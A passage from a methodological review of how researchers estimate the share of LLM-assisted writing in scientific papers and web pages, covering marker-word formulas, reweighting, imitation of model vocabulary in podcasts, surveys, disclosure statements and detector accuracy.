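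The date of a rule also determines the direction of the error. If a rule adds marker words after 2022, the increase looks like LLM use. If it takes effect in 2021 or 2022, a fitted line may extend the one-time increase as a trend and predict too many marker words for later years, which makes the estimate of LLM use too low. None of the formulas in the preceding sections has a term for such rules. A researcher could add a term for the date each journal's rule took effect, or leave the affected sections of papers out of both periods.

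The clearest dated example of a venue rule change is arXiv's rule of 31 October 2025 against unpublished review and position papers in computer science. It could distort later comparisons because the mixture model has a higher false-positive rate for those papers than for others (13.1% against 1.9%), and because they contain more LLM text. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* gives corrected estimates for 2025 of 28.2% for review papers and 18.9% for the rest.

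The rule affects some areas much more than others. Review and position papers make up 49.2% of arXiv's Computers & Society category but only 2.4% of Computer Vision. If the 2025 rates for all of computer science applied to Computers & Society, about 23% of its text would involve LLMs. Removing every review paper would lower this to 18.9%, even if the remaining papers did not change.

Using an outdated error rate would make the drop look even larger. The old mix of reviews and other papers had an average false-positive rate of about 7.4%, but the rate for the remaining papers is 1.9%. A researcher who still corrected for 7.4% would estimate LLM use at about 14%, an apparent fall of nine points. The real effect should be smaller, because arXiv still accepts reviews that have passed peer review elsewhere.

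Correcting reviews and other papers separately, as *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* does, would avoid this error in later data. Hubarava and Ineichen's AI collection includes about six months of papers posted under the new rule, but their regression doesn't account for the rule. Their statistics and biology collections are a useful comparison because the rule covers only computer science.

### Matching, reweighting and splitting growth

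One way researchers account for a changing mix of papers is matching, which compares similar papers from both periods, such as those by the same authors or in the same journals. Matching is easy to understand but leaves out new authors and journals, which may use LLMs differently.

Reweighting keeps every group but gives each a fixed share of the total. Visokay and colleagues divided web pages by language, length, type of domain and how central the site is in the network of links between sites. They then calculated what the AI share would be if every type of domain had the same mix of languages, lengths and centrality.

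| Pages in August 2026 | Actual mix | Common mix |
|---|---|---|
| .com | 29.5% | 26.4% |
| .org | 14.6% | 13.4% |
| .edu | 6.1% | 7.0% |
| .gov | 5.8% | 7.5% |

Reweighting lowers the .com figure mainly because .com sites have more pages in English, where AI text is more common. The gap between .com and .gov shrinks from 23.6 to 18.9 points, so differences in the mix of pages explain about a fifth of the gap. The adjusted .gov and .edu figures are less certain because many kinds of page are rare or absent on those sites. The kinds that occur cover only 22.5% of the common mix for .gov and 16.6% for .edu, so the statistical model predicts the rest.

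Adjusting for differences in domain, length and centrality barely changes the gap between English-only pages and pages without English. The AI shares are 32.5% and 16.8% after the adjustment, compared with 32.8% and 17.0% before it.

Reweighting can also show how far off the word-count formula is when LLM use is highest among authors who previously used fewer marker words. Using the same 251 words for every country, Holzwarth and colleagues estimate LLM use at 68% for all papers in 2025. That is close to the 72% for countries where most people aren't native English speakers, even though almost a third of the papers with a known country come from mainly English-speaking countries. The table uses 1,000 papers to show why.

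| | Mainly English-speaking | Other countries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 316 | 684 | 1,000 |
| Expected to lack marker words without LLMs | 20 | 122 | 142 |
| Of those, now contain a marker word | 7 | 88 | 95 |
| Estimated LLM-assisted papers | 117 | 492 | 609 |

The formula for all papers divides 95 by 142 and gives 67%, almost exactly the published figure. But applying each group's rate to all its papers gives 609 assisted papers, or 61%. If the two group estimates are right, the combined formula overestimates LLM use by about six percentage points.

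Estimating each country separately and weighting it by its number of papers avoids this and gives 57% for the 20 countries with the most papers. These calculations use paper counts from 2017 to 2025, so the mix for 2025 alone may differ somewhat. They also depend on the uncertain country estimates, especially the low ones for English-speaking countries. Holzwarth and colleagues' higher figures for 2025, 77% for the full year and 89% for December, are based on a different set of words, so the table can't be used to correct them. But they also combine all countries and could be too high for the same reason.

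A researcher can also split growth into a part that happened within groups and a part that came from changes in their shares. Visokay and colleagues use a formula that the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published in 1955. If a group's share of pages goes from w₀ to w₁ and its AI prevalence from p₀ to p₁, its contribution to overall growth is

```
w₁p₁ − w₀p₀ = ((w₀ + w₁)/2)(p₁ − p₀) + ((p₀ + p₁)/2)(w₁ − w₀)
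```

The first term is the change in prevalence within the group, and the second is the effect of the change in the group's share. Averaging the old and new values avoids choosing one date as the standard.

From December 2021 to August 2026, the AI share of web pages grew by 21.7 percentage points. Visokay and colleagues attribute 15.7 of those points to a rising AI share on the least central sites, such as those of small businesses and local organisations, and 1.4 to growth in those sites' share of pages.

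The remaining 4.6 points come from more central sites. Prevalence within those groups rose by about 16 points, which would have added about 5.5 points to the total if their share of pages had not shrunk. The rounded figures below reproduce the published split.

| | Share of pages, 2021 → 2026 | AI prevalence, 2021 → 2026 | Growth within group | Effect of changing share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least central sites | 60% → 70% | 2% → 26% | +15.6 points | +1.4 points |
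| More central sites | 40% → 30% | 1% → 17% | +5.6 points | −0.9 points |

Changes in the groups' shares added only about half a point to the total, because the loss from more central sites offset most of the gain from less central ones. Almost all of the rise in AI text on the web happened within these groups.

This result applies only to the groups in the calculation. If shops replaced hobby sites among the least central pages, the formula would count the difference as growth within that group. The formula also uses prevalence estimates that already include any error from changes in the detector's accuracy, so it can't show whether the estimated growth is too high.

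How researchers should weight each group of papers depends on the question. To estimate how much of today's literature involves LLMs, they should weight groups by their current share of papers and use a separate baseline for each. To find out whether people in the same groups now write differently, they should hold each group's share constant. If LLMs help some groups publish more, the two answers will differ, and that difference is one of the effects of LLMs.

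## People who copy the style of models, and people who avoid it

A pre-2022 baseline can mislead even when the mix of authors, topics and journals stays the same, because it predates people copying or avoiding the style of LLMs. If an author has picked up "underscore" from reading LLM text, a paper they write without AI can look LLM-assisted. Deleting "delve" from a ChatGPT draft can make it look unaided.

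| What changes | Effect on an estimate based on marker words |
|---|---|
| Unaided authors pick up marker words | Too high |
| Unaided authors avoid marker words | Too low |
| LLM users delete marker words or tell the model not to use them | Too low |
| Newer models use the old marker words less | Too low |

### How far new habits could move the estimate

In the full biomedical papers that Holzwarth and colleagues studied, the share with at least one of 251 marker words rose from 83% in 2022 to 95% in 2025. If the share among papers written without AI had stayed at 83%, their formula would estimate that 12/17, or 71%, of the 2025 papers involved AI. (They report 68% because they also extend the earlier upward trend.) If 90% of papers written without AI now contained a marker word, the estimate would be 5/10, or 50%.

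Avoiding the style of models lowers the estimate of how much writing involves AI. The last column of this table shows the result if authors had removed all the marker words from 3% of assisted papers.

| Unaided papers with a marker word | Estimate if all assisted papers have one | Estimate if 97% of assisted papers have one |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 75% | 88% |
| 83% | 71% | 86% |
| 86% | 64% | 82% |
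| 90% | 50% | 71% |

Imitation and avoidance can cancel out. If 90% of unaided papers and 97% of assisted papers contain a marker word, the estimate is 71%, the same as if nobody had changed their habits.

A rise from 83% to 90% doesn't require a large change in how people write, because a typical paper in the sample has about 5,000 words and needs only one marker word to count. If marker words were scattered at random across papers, unaided authors would have to use them only about 30% more often to produce that rise. The increase in use would have to be larger if some authors use many marker words and others hardly any, because many of the extra words would then land in papers that already had one.

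### What podcasts show

Word counts in published text can't distinguish direct LLM use from people picking up words that LLMs favor, as Kobak and colleagues acknowledge. Several teams have therefore studied speech, because people can't paste ChatGPT's output into a spontaneous conversation.

*Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) was the first large study, and the team has since extended it with podcasts up to April 2026. They collected 1.4 million English-language episodes and kept those with regular exchanges between at least two speakers. They then trained a classifier to recognize spontaneous speech from hesitations, repetitions and similar signs, which left 824,634 episodes. They transcribed everything with one program because YouTube's own transcripts show a sudden rise in "um" around May 2020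 that probably came from a change of software.

To find the words ChatGPT favors, researchers had GPT models edit human texts and compared word use before and after. They then estimated how often people would have said each word without ChatGPT, using a synthetic control, which is a weighted average of the frequencies of other words that had followed the same trend before November 2022. For the control, they chose only words that GPT models use about as often as people do. They also left out the 20 words closest in meaning to the one under study, because a speaker who picks up "delve" may say "explore" less often.

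Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, "delve" appeared in 44% more science and technology podcast episodes than its synthetic control predicted (95% interval 22% to 63%). The team repeated the calculation for 100 comparison words, and none deviated as sharply from its earlier trend. The excess was 32% in education podcasts and 31% in business podcasts, though the education result could more easily be due to chance. Sports podcasts showed no rise.

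The pattern extends beyond "delve". Of the 36 words that GPT models favor most, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts relative to their controls, 13 of them clearly. These words typically peaked at about 50% above their controls. The team also tested 28 placebo dates, all early enough to exclude the period after ChatGPT's release, and found no comparable change at any of them.

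Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, found a smaller rise in 22.1 million words from 17 science and technology podcasts. They took equal numbers of episodes from each podcast before and after 2022. Use of 20 LLM-associated words rose by the equivalent of about 23%, while use of 87 synonyms rose by about 3%, which could be due to chance. Use of some well-known markers fell, "crucial" by 25% and "realm" by 18%. Use of "align" rose, but perhaps because people were talking more about aligning AI with human values.

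"Delve" rose by 47% in these podcasts, close to Yakura and colleagues' figure, but the change wasn't statistically significant. The word is so rare in speech that the result is based on roughly 30 uses before 2022 and 50 after. Even with equal numbers of episodes, the *Lex Fridman* podcast supplied about 21% of the earlier words and 31% of the later ones, so part of the change could reflect one host and his guests.

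### Why scripted talks are weaker evidence

Some of the early evidence came from prepared speech. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared more than 30,000 machine learning papers with 1,000 conference presentations and found that words such as "significant" had become more common in both. Yakura and colleagues also found a rise in "delve" in 360,445 academic talks on YouTube.

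Neither result is strong evidence that people imitate models, because a speaker may be reading from a script that ChatGPT wrote or repeating sentences from a paper that it edited.

Podcasts reduce this problem but don't remove it. Anderson and colleagues note that hosts may prepare questions in advance and read out advertisements. The classifier in the larger study was right about 90% of the time, so some scripted episodes probably remain. If a tenth of the remaining episodes were scripted, and spontaneous speakers hadn't changed at all, "delve" would have had to become more than five times as common in the scripted ones to produce a 44% rise. That is possible, since the word became about ten times as common in articles published by MDPI between 2021 and 2024, but it would explain the whole rise only if scripts closely resembled journal articles.

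### What happens after people read a model's words

Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which participants could not have been reading from a script. In a picture-guessing game, 496 people talked with a chatbot that always used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". The researchers chose which one at random for each person. After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used a given word 58% of the time if the chatbot had used it, and 23% of the time if the chatbot had used its synonym. Only 15 participants noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

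This is good evidence that a model's word choice can cause a person to choose the same word. But the experiment showed only that the effect lasts at least a few minutes, not that it lasts for months, and the participants were describing the same kinds of object for the same purpose. Choosing "mug" over "cup" also has no downside, whereas colleagues and editors may object when a scientist writes "delve".

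*Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026) studied real ChatGPT conversations in eight languages and found that users moved towards the model's style about as much as people move towards a human partner's. ChatGPT adapted to its users far more than they adapted to it. Even this ordinary level of imitation could change the language if hundreds of millions of people imitate the same few models.

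Studies of writing suggest that exposure to a model changes people's text much less than having the model write it does. In a randomized trial by Abdulhai and colleagues, participants who used an LLM only for advice or in place of a search engine wrote essays that were closer to unaided human essays than to LLM-generated ones. Heavy users' essays formed a separate cluster. However, participants may have chosen how heavily to use the tool, so the two groups could have differed from the start.

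An LLM can also influence what people write about. *Reactive Writers* (2026) found that topics an AI assistant suggested turned up in the sentences participants wrote themselves, as well as in the suggestions they accepted. A count of style words would miss this kind of influence.

A more direct test of the baseline would be to randomly assign people to read a lot of either LLM text or human text on the same subjects for several weeks, then have both groups write under supervision without AI. The difference in how often the two groups use marker words would measure how much exposure alone increases their use.

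### Why "delve" became rarer

Avoidance is easier to see in published text, because some of the best-known marker words have become less common while LLM use has kept growing. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (Geng and Trotta, 2025) tracked words in the abstracts of 1.29 million arXiv papers from 2018 to 2024. "Delve", "intricate", "realm" and several others began to fall in April 2024, just after widely read papers had named such words as signs of ChatGPT. "Significant" and "additionally" kept rising. Geng and Trotta had identified those two as ChatGPT words in an earlier paper, but it was cited far less, and both words are too ordinary to make a reader suspicious.

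The obvious rival explanation is that the models changed. Another team attributed the fall to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Geng and Trotta reply that a new model would have caused a later drop. Their argument is reasonable for the first weeks of the decline, since authors can edit an abstract on the day they post it, but it barely applies to what happened afterwards.

Measurements by Yakura and colleagues show how much the models' own vocabulary has changed. They had five GPT models revise arXiv abstracts and compared the odds of "delve" appearing in the revised and original versions. The table gives the odds ratios for four of the models. The last column converts these into shares of abstracts containing the word, assuming that 0.1% of human abstracts do.

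| Model | Odds of "delve", revised against original | Share of revised abstracts with "delve" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 380 to 1 | 28% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 100 to 1 | 9% |
| GPT-4o | 40 to 1 | 4% |
| GPT-5 | 0.7 to 1 | 0.07% |

An author who switched from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o would therefore have used "delve" far less often without trying to avoid it. GPT-4-turbo was available before GPT-4o, so some authors may already have switched by April 2024. GPT-5 uses the word less than people do, so a paper that contains "delve" is now, if anything, slightly less likely to have gone through that model.

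Speech gives better evidence that people avoid "delve". Its use in podcasts peaked around the middle of 2024 and then fell below the level its synthetic control predicted, by 15% in science and technology and 35% in a sample covering all subjects. The interval for the 35% figure is wide, from 7% to 57%. If speakers had only stopped hearing the word from ChatGPT, their use of it should have returned to the predicted level. The fall below that level suggests that some of them now consider the word embarrassing.

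If authors who don't use LLMs also avoid "delve", the pre-2022 trend overestimates how often they would now use it. Subtracting the predicted frequency from the observed one then underestimates how much LLMs contribute.

### Markers that fade and markers that replace them

Many other words also became less common in 2025. Thelwall and Kousha tracked 80 LLM-associated terms in the full text of MDPI articles. Only four became rarer between 2023 and 2024, but 30 did between 2024 and 2025. The share of articles containing "delve" fell from 4.9% to 2.1%, and "meticulously" fell from 5.0% to 3.1%. Over the same year, "underscoring" rose from 8.3% to 17.2%, and "robust" rose from 28.6% to 41.8%.

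A researcher who measured LLM use at MDPI by "delve" alone would conclude that it fell by more than half in 2025, or that it doubled if they used "underscoring" instead. Large sets of words are less prone to this error, but only if they include words that newer models favor. Holzwarth and colleagues chose their marker words from a list of words that had become more common by 2024, so their estimates for later years could miss some newer patterns in LLM writing.

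Thelwall and Kousha suggest that authors may be avoiding the best-known terms, switching to other models, or using models whose makers have retrained them. The share of abstracts containing "crucial" fell from 9.9% to 7.9%, while the share of full texts containing it rose slightly, from 59.5% to 60.6%. This pattern suggests avoidance by authors who check their abstracts more carefully than the rest of the paper, since a new model that uses "crucial" less should lower both figures. The evidence isn't decisive, because growing LLM use in the body of papers could hide a fall there.

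Korean abstracts offer stronger evidence that changes in the models affect word use. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (Lee, 2026) compares 398,296 abstracts published between 2018 and August 2026 with abstracts written by five models. The set of rising words changed between 2025 and 2026, and a Korean model released in late 2024 produced the words that had peaked that year. Lee concludes that the change is consistent with authors switching to a newer generation of models.

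Newer markers can be constructions instead of single words. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* compared language processing papers from 2019 and 2026 and counted "rather than", which writers often use to say what a claim is not. Its rate rose from 0.13 to 0.99 per 1,000 words. The rate was even higher in papers that three OpenAI models wrote for the study from real titles and abstracts.

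They conjecture that the habit comes from training models on people's preferences. Raters and automated scoring models both tend to favor responses with the construction. A rater sees one response at a time and may find the contrast precise, but someone reading a whole paper sees it repeatedly. Two researchers who didn't know where each sentence came from found about one in ten of the 2026 uses annoying, and almost none of those from 2019.

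That annoyance gives authors a reason to delete "rather than", as they did with "delve". The researchers suspect that a model trained to avoid only this phrase would make the same contrast in other words. If they are right, each list of markers will work for a few years and then need replacing. The 2026 figure lies between the rate in old papers and the rate in generated ones. This could be because LLMs wrote part of the text or because authors picked up the habit from reading LLM output, and the figure can't show which.

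LLM users can also hide the signs deliberately. When Geng and Trotta told GPT-4o-mini not to use "realm", "pivotal", "intricate" or "showcasing", those words became much rarer in the abstracts it revised, though some still appeared. Using a detector instead of counting words might not help, since Binoculars gave the revised abstracts almost the same scores as the originals, with or without the instruction.

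### Whether imitation is small and slow

Kobak and colleagues think that people borrowing LLM words has a much smaller and slower effect than direct LLM use, and Holzwarth and colleagues agree. Neither team tested this in scientific writing, but for rare words, other evidence supports the claim that the effect is much smaller.

"Delve" appeared in 0.5% of MDPI articles in 2021 and 4.9% in 2024. If authors writing without AI had increased their use of it by 44%, as podcast speakers did, that would explain only about 0.2 of the 4.4 percentage points of growth. The evidence from "underscore" is even clearer. It is one of the words GPT models favor most, and its use in biomedical papers rose more than fivefold between 2022 and 2024, but in science and technology podcasts it became less common relative to its control. People who had picked up the word from ChatGPT should have started saying it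 too, unless they consider it suitable only for writing.

The use of common words has risen much less in relative terms, so people copying the style of models could explain more of the increase. The share of MDPI articles containing "crucial" doubled from 30% to 60% between 2021 and 2024. A 44% rise among authors writing without AI would explain almost half of that, although "crucial" became rarer in the podcasts that Anderson and colleagues studied.

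Estimates that rely on large sets of words are also more vulnerable to imitation. If unaided biomedical authors had increased their use of all 251 marker words by 23%, the average rise in those podcasts, about 89% of unaided papers would contain at least one, assuming the words were scattered at random. The estimate for 2025 would then be about 55% instead of 71%. This is only an illustration, since the podcast study covered 20 words and scientists may not write as podcast guests talk. Still, imitation much smaller than direct editing could lower the estimate by 16 points.

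The evidence for slow imitation is weaker. Words typical of model output had become visibly more common in podcasts within 18 months of ChatGPT's release, and "delve" had peaked by mid-2024. Speakers seem to have picked up these words about as quickly as authors began using ChatGPT.

Results from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange suggest that exposure alone doesn't change everyone's writing. *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (Liu, 2026) counted 56 marker words in 3.8 million answers on 170 sites from 2019 to 2024. The words rose by about 29% relative to comparison words on the third of sites where users edited answers least, but didn't rise on the third where they edited most. People on both kinds of site could read LLM text elsewhere, so if reading it were enough, the words should have risen on both.

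The result could also arise because careful authors remove the words. The difference between sites also appears among answers that nobody edited after posting, but authors may have revised those answers beforehand. Liu couldn't observe who used an LLM, and can't tell from the data whether authors on heavily edited sites used LLMs less or hid their use better.

Researchers could test for imitation in existing papers by comparing the words that LLMs overuse with the words they underuse. LLM revision makes "is" and "are" rarer, and both have continued to decline in arXiv abstracts, but Yakura and colleagues found no general decline in podcasts in the words that ChatGPT underuses. If people copy words they meet often but don't drop words they meet less, imitation should affect only the first kind. A clearly higher estimate of LLM use from rising words than from falling ones would then point to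 imitation. Geng and Trotta recommend using falling words because authors are less likely to notice and reverse such changes.

Patterns within documents can also help distinguish copied style from model use. If authors borrow single words, a new marker should often appear beside the older words it competes with, whereas a model that rewrites the whole text should remove the older words together. In Korean abstracts from 2026, Lee found a plain verb meaning "examine" in 7.3% of those with a rising marker and 12.7% of those without one. This fits rewriting better than word-by-word borrowing, but an author who has adopted the whole style would leave the same pattern.

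The most informative study would follow individual people. Anderson and colleagues describe one that would record how much LLM text people encounter and how they use AI, then track their word choice over several years. They consider it extremely difficult to carry out.

### Whether imitation counts as AI influence

Whether it is an error to count imitation as AI use depends on what a study is measuring. If a journal wants to know how many authors should have disclosed LLM use, a scientist who picked up "underscore" from reading should count as unaided. The right comparison is with text that people write today without AI but after reading LLM text. Pre-2022 text can't provide that comparison because its authors had never read LLM text.

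A linguist who wants to know how much LLMs have changed scientific English would instead compare current writing with how people would write if LLMs didn't exist. A trend from before 2022 is the right kind of baseline for this, and imitation of LLMs counts as part of the effect. *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic* (2026) describes how this influence could work. LLMs change how often people encounter each way of saying something, but people still choose which one to use.

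The same data give different answers to the two questions. In the example where 90% of unaided papers contain a marker word, half of all papers are LLM-assisted, and the share of papers with a marker word has risen by 12 points since 2022. Assisted papers account for 8.5 of those points, because all of them contain a marker word and only 83% would have before. Unaided papers account for the other 3.5. The journal should report that authors used an LLM on 50% of papers. The linguist should count all 12 points as a change in the language, if the unaided authors picked up the words from LLMs.

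## Surveys and recorded writing as independent checks

Surveys, disclosure statements and recordings of people writing don't depend on pre-LLM text, so they could reveal an error shared by every method that uses such text as a baseline.

### What researchers say they do

Holzwarth and colleagues collected ten surveys that asked about uses of LLMs likely to affect a paper's text. The table shows seven of them.

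| Fieldwork | Respondents | Use of LLMs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| June–July 2023 | 3,838 postdocs | Refining text | 20% |
| July–August 2023 | 2,165 authors in PubMed | Writing or editing manuscripts | 22% |
| November 2023–April 2024 | 816 researchers | Direct writing, overall | 43% |
| March–April 2024 | 1,043 researchers (Wiley) | Proofreading and editing | 38% |
| March–May 2024 | 5,229 researchers (*Nature*) | Editing their paper | 28% |
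| April–June 2024 | 226 medical researchers | Writing | 8% |
| July–August 2025 | 341–557 people in academia, healthcare and other fields (Wiley) | Writing assistance | Over 70% |

*Nature* published its survey in May 2025, but the answers were already a year old, so they should be compared with estimates for 2024. Far fewer respondents had used AI to draft than to edit. According to Gavi's *Will AI Help or Hinder Scientific Publishing?*, about 8% had used it to write a first draft, translate a paper or summarize other articles for use in their own.

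The publisher Wiley surveyed 2,430 researchers in 2025, and 84% used AI for some purpose, according to its press release, *AI Adoption Jumps to 84 Among Researchers*. Far fewer answered the questions about writing. If Wiley asked only AI users those questions, 70% of them would be about 59% of all researchers.

A newer survey by the publisher Springer Nature is harder to compare because it combines reading with writing. *Early-career researchers lead shift towards AI-first discovery in research workflows* (2026) reports that nearly half of more than 10,400 respondents often use AI for "information gathering and editing".

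Surveys can understate LLM use because some researchers won't admit to it, or overstate it because people interested in AI may be more likely to respond. Suppose 40% of researchers use LLMs for writing and are twice as likely as the others to respond. They would make up 57% of respondents. If a quarter of them denied using LLMs, the survey estimate would be 43%, which is close to the true figure only because the two errors nearly cancel.

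Surveys also count people who use LLMs, while most estimates from text count papers. If 70% of researchers use an LLM for writing, each on half of their papers, a paper with one writer has a 35% chance of involving an LLM. With three writers who decide independently, the chance is 73%, and with five it is 88%.

Usage logs avoid the problem of reluctant or forgetful respondents. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analyzed over half a million messages from 1,819 scientists on a ChatGPT plan for academic researchers. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages. But everyone in the sample had signed up for ChatGPT, so the logs can't show how many scientists use it. They also don't show how much of ChatGPT's wording ended up in papers.

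### What authors declare

Far fewer authors declare AI use in their papers than report it in surveys. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, searched 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found 76 (0.1%) that disclosed AI help with writing. The rate rose to 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025. *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* found disclosure statements in 51 of 2,046 empirical articles (2.5%).

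Rates are somewhat higher among manuscripts submitted to medical journals. In 2023, the JAMA Network's journals began requiring all authors to answer a question about AI. *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI* (Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues) found that 2.7% of 82,829 manuscripts declared some use, rising from 1.6% in September 2023 to 4.2% in May 2025. *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals* (AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, 2026) found that 5.7% of 25,114 manuscripts did.

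The best comparison between disclosure and detection comes from the American Association for Cancer Research, which requires authors to disclose AI use. Evanko and Di Natale ran a detector on submissions to the association's ten journals and found AI text in 23% of abstracts from 2024 (*Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*). Price (2025) reports that fewer than a quarter of authors disclosed their use (*AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews*). False positives can't explain much of the difference, because the detector flagged only 40 of 18,467 abstracts submitted before ChatGPT.

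He and Bu estimate that in early 2025, about 40 papers showed signs of AI use for each one that disclosed it. However, they calculate this ratio by dividing the share of content that was AI-generated, about 17%, by the share of papers with a disclosure. If an LLM wrote a third of the text in a typical assisted paper, about half of all papers would be assisted, and the ratio would be 120 to 1. Their estimate of AI content also comes from a mixture model, so the ratio still depends on old text.

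Authors who don't disclose AI use haven't necessarily broken a rule. Many journals require disclosure when AI helps revise or edit a paper but not when it checks grammar, and Matsubara considers the criteria unclear (*Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, 2026). Oxford University Press surveyed around 2,600 researchers (Research Agenda, *AI and the research system*, 2026), and 74% were unclear about when to disclose AI use (Oxford University Press, *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence*, 2026). Authors may also fear that a disclosure will count against them.

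*Researchers ‘not fully disclosing’ AI use, OUP survey reveals* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that nearly half of journal authors in the same survey failed to acknowledge the full extent of their AI use. The true share may be higher. If half of all users disclosed, the 5.7% who disclosed AI use at the BMJ journals would mean that only about 11% of authors had used it, well below the figures in most surveys. The different dates may explain some of this gap, but authors may also overstate how often they disclose.

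Disclosures give a minimum for AI use, since authors have little reason to invent it. Recent articles with disclosures can also be used to test whether a detector flags AI-assisted text. Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied 7,251 articles in *JAMA Network Open* for *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*. Fifteen articles disclosed AI help with writing, and the detector flagged six of them. If it catches 40% of assisted articles, the 11.3% it flagged in March 2025 would correspond to about 28%. But with only fifteen articles, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 16% to 68%, which would put AI use between 17% and 71%. Some of the fifteen may also have contained too little AI text to reach the detector's 10% threshold. Wolfrath and colleagues sensibly did not adjust their estimate for missed articles in this way.

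### Recordings of people writing

Recording people as they write can show which words came from a model without relying on anyone to admit it. For *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026) had 99 people write in an online editor that logged every change. In each session of about 90 minutes, participants wrote four texts of 350–450 words, the first without AI. For the other three, they could ask one of five models to continue the text or revise a passage, then accept or reject the result.

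The team discarded texts containing more than 60 characters pasted from elsewhere. This left 362 of 452 texts, 95 of which were written unaided. The collection, AITDNA, records whether each word came from the person, the model or a mixture of both.

Even with such a complete record, the prevalence of AI writing depends on how it is defined. About 74% of the texts had some AI help. The published scores imply that about 59% were at least half AI-written, and in an average text 51% of the words came from a model.

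AITDNA can be used to measure a detector's sensitivity on realistic mixed writing. The scores imply that Pangram's commercial detector caught about 97% of texts that were at least half AI-written, and GPTZero about 90%. Pangram also flagged 15.5% of the texts below that threshold, which Dycke and colleagues count as false positives. But more than a third of the texts below the threshold were partly AI-written, so all of Pangram's false positives could be correct detections in a study of any AI assistance.

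The detectors were worse at identifying which sentences came from a model. Pangram flagged 33.5% of mostly human sentences, partly because it marks passages that can contain both human and AI sentences. These errors would affect an estimate of the share of AI sentences more than a count of papers with some AI text.

The detectors also couldn't separate polishing from other AI help. When the team treated AI sentences as acceptable if the writer had only asked for language polishing, Pangram flagged 60% of all acceptable sentences and GPTZero flagged 54%. A journal that allows polishing therefore can't use a flag as evidence that an author broke its rules.

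Mixed writing also differs from the text in many detector benchmarks. An AITDNA text switches between human and AI writing about 23 times on average, compared with fewer than three times in one widely used benchmark made by inserting AI passages into human text. A detector's sensitivity measured on such benchmarks may not apply to papers that people wrote with AI.

AITDNA also has gaps. Participants didn't have the chat window that most ChatGPT users know, and Dycke and colleagues warn that laboratory conditions affect how people write. An earlier collection, *CoAuthor* (2022), covers 1,445 sessions by 63 writers, but they could only accept or decline short suggestions from GPT-3. According to *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?* (2026), no public dataset captures people pasting in a whole AI text and editing it lightly, so that study had to simulate 400 such sessions.

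### Can recruited writers replace old text?

New unaided texts from recruited writers could provide a baseline that old text can't, because those writers have spent years reading LLM output. But the 95 unaided texts in AITDNA are too few. A detector that flagged none of them could still have a false-positive rate of about 3%. Estimates from word counts would be even less certain. In biomedicine, 83% of papers contained one of Holzwarth and colleagues' 251 marker words in 2022. If 83% of 95 new unaided papers did too, the true share could be anywhere from about 75% to 91%. That range is wide enough to include both no change since 2022 and enough human imitation of LLM wording to lower the estimate of LLM use for 2025 from 71% to 50%. Narrowing it to two points either way would take nearly 1,400 papers.

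AITDNA's participants also wrote a few hundred words in one sitting, whereas several authors may revise a biomedical paper over months. Dycke and colleagues chose crowd workers who had written good essays in a pilot round. People in a study about AI may also avoid words that sound like ChatGPT. The filter for pasted text can't detect chatbot answers retyped from another screen.

Researchers could still recruit writers to measure how unaided style has changed since 2022. They could give scientists the results of papers published in 2021, have them write new abstracts under supervision, and compare these with the originals. The topics would be the same, so differences in marker words would come from the writers, the setting or changes in style. Some participants could write in their own offices with only a screen recording, which would help show how much the setting matters.

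Nobody has collected unaided scientific writing on that scale, and new datasets still rely on old text. *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (November 2026) takes its human-written examples from BBC articles, introductions to computer science papers from 2020 and 2021, and a collection of short stories published in 2016.

### Estimates for scientific papers

The published estimates for 2024 mostly lie between 12% and 52%. The table also includes some for 2025, where the range is wider.

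| Study | Year | Texts | What it counts | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray | 2024 | All fields | Papers | Surplus over earlier growth | 12% |
| Kobak and colleagues | 2024 | PubMed | Abstracts | Frequency gap | At least 13.5% |
| Kousha and Thelwall | 2024 | PubMed Central | Papers | Rise of one word | At least 16% |
| Liang and colleagues | September 2024 | Computer science | Sentences in abstracts | Mixture model | 22.5% |
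| Evanko and Di Natale | 2024 | Cancer journal submissions | Abstracts | Detector | 23% |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | 2024 | Open-access biomedicine | Abstracts | Many marker words | 31% |
| Geng and Trotta | Early 2024 | Computer science | Strength of ChatGPT's style in abstracts | Mixture model | 35% |
| Siler | 2024 | Four publishers | Articles | Overlap of marker-word rates | 36% |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | 2024 | Open-access biomedicine | Papers | Many marker words | 52% |
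| Wolfrath and colleagues | March 2025 | *JAMA Network Open* | Articles with over 10% AI text | Detector | 11% |
| Siler | 2025 | Four publishers | Articles | Overlap of marker-word rates | 57% |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | 2025 | Open-access biomedicine | Papers | Many marker words | 77% |

Much of the spread for 2024 comes from differences in what the studies measure. Gray, Kobak and colleagues, and Kousha and Thelwall all give minimum figures, which could be correct even if the true share were 52%. Holzwarth and colleagues' estimate falls from 52% to 31% when they analyze abstracts instead of full papers from the same collection, which accounts for 21 of the 40 points between the highest and lowest figures.

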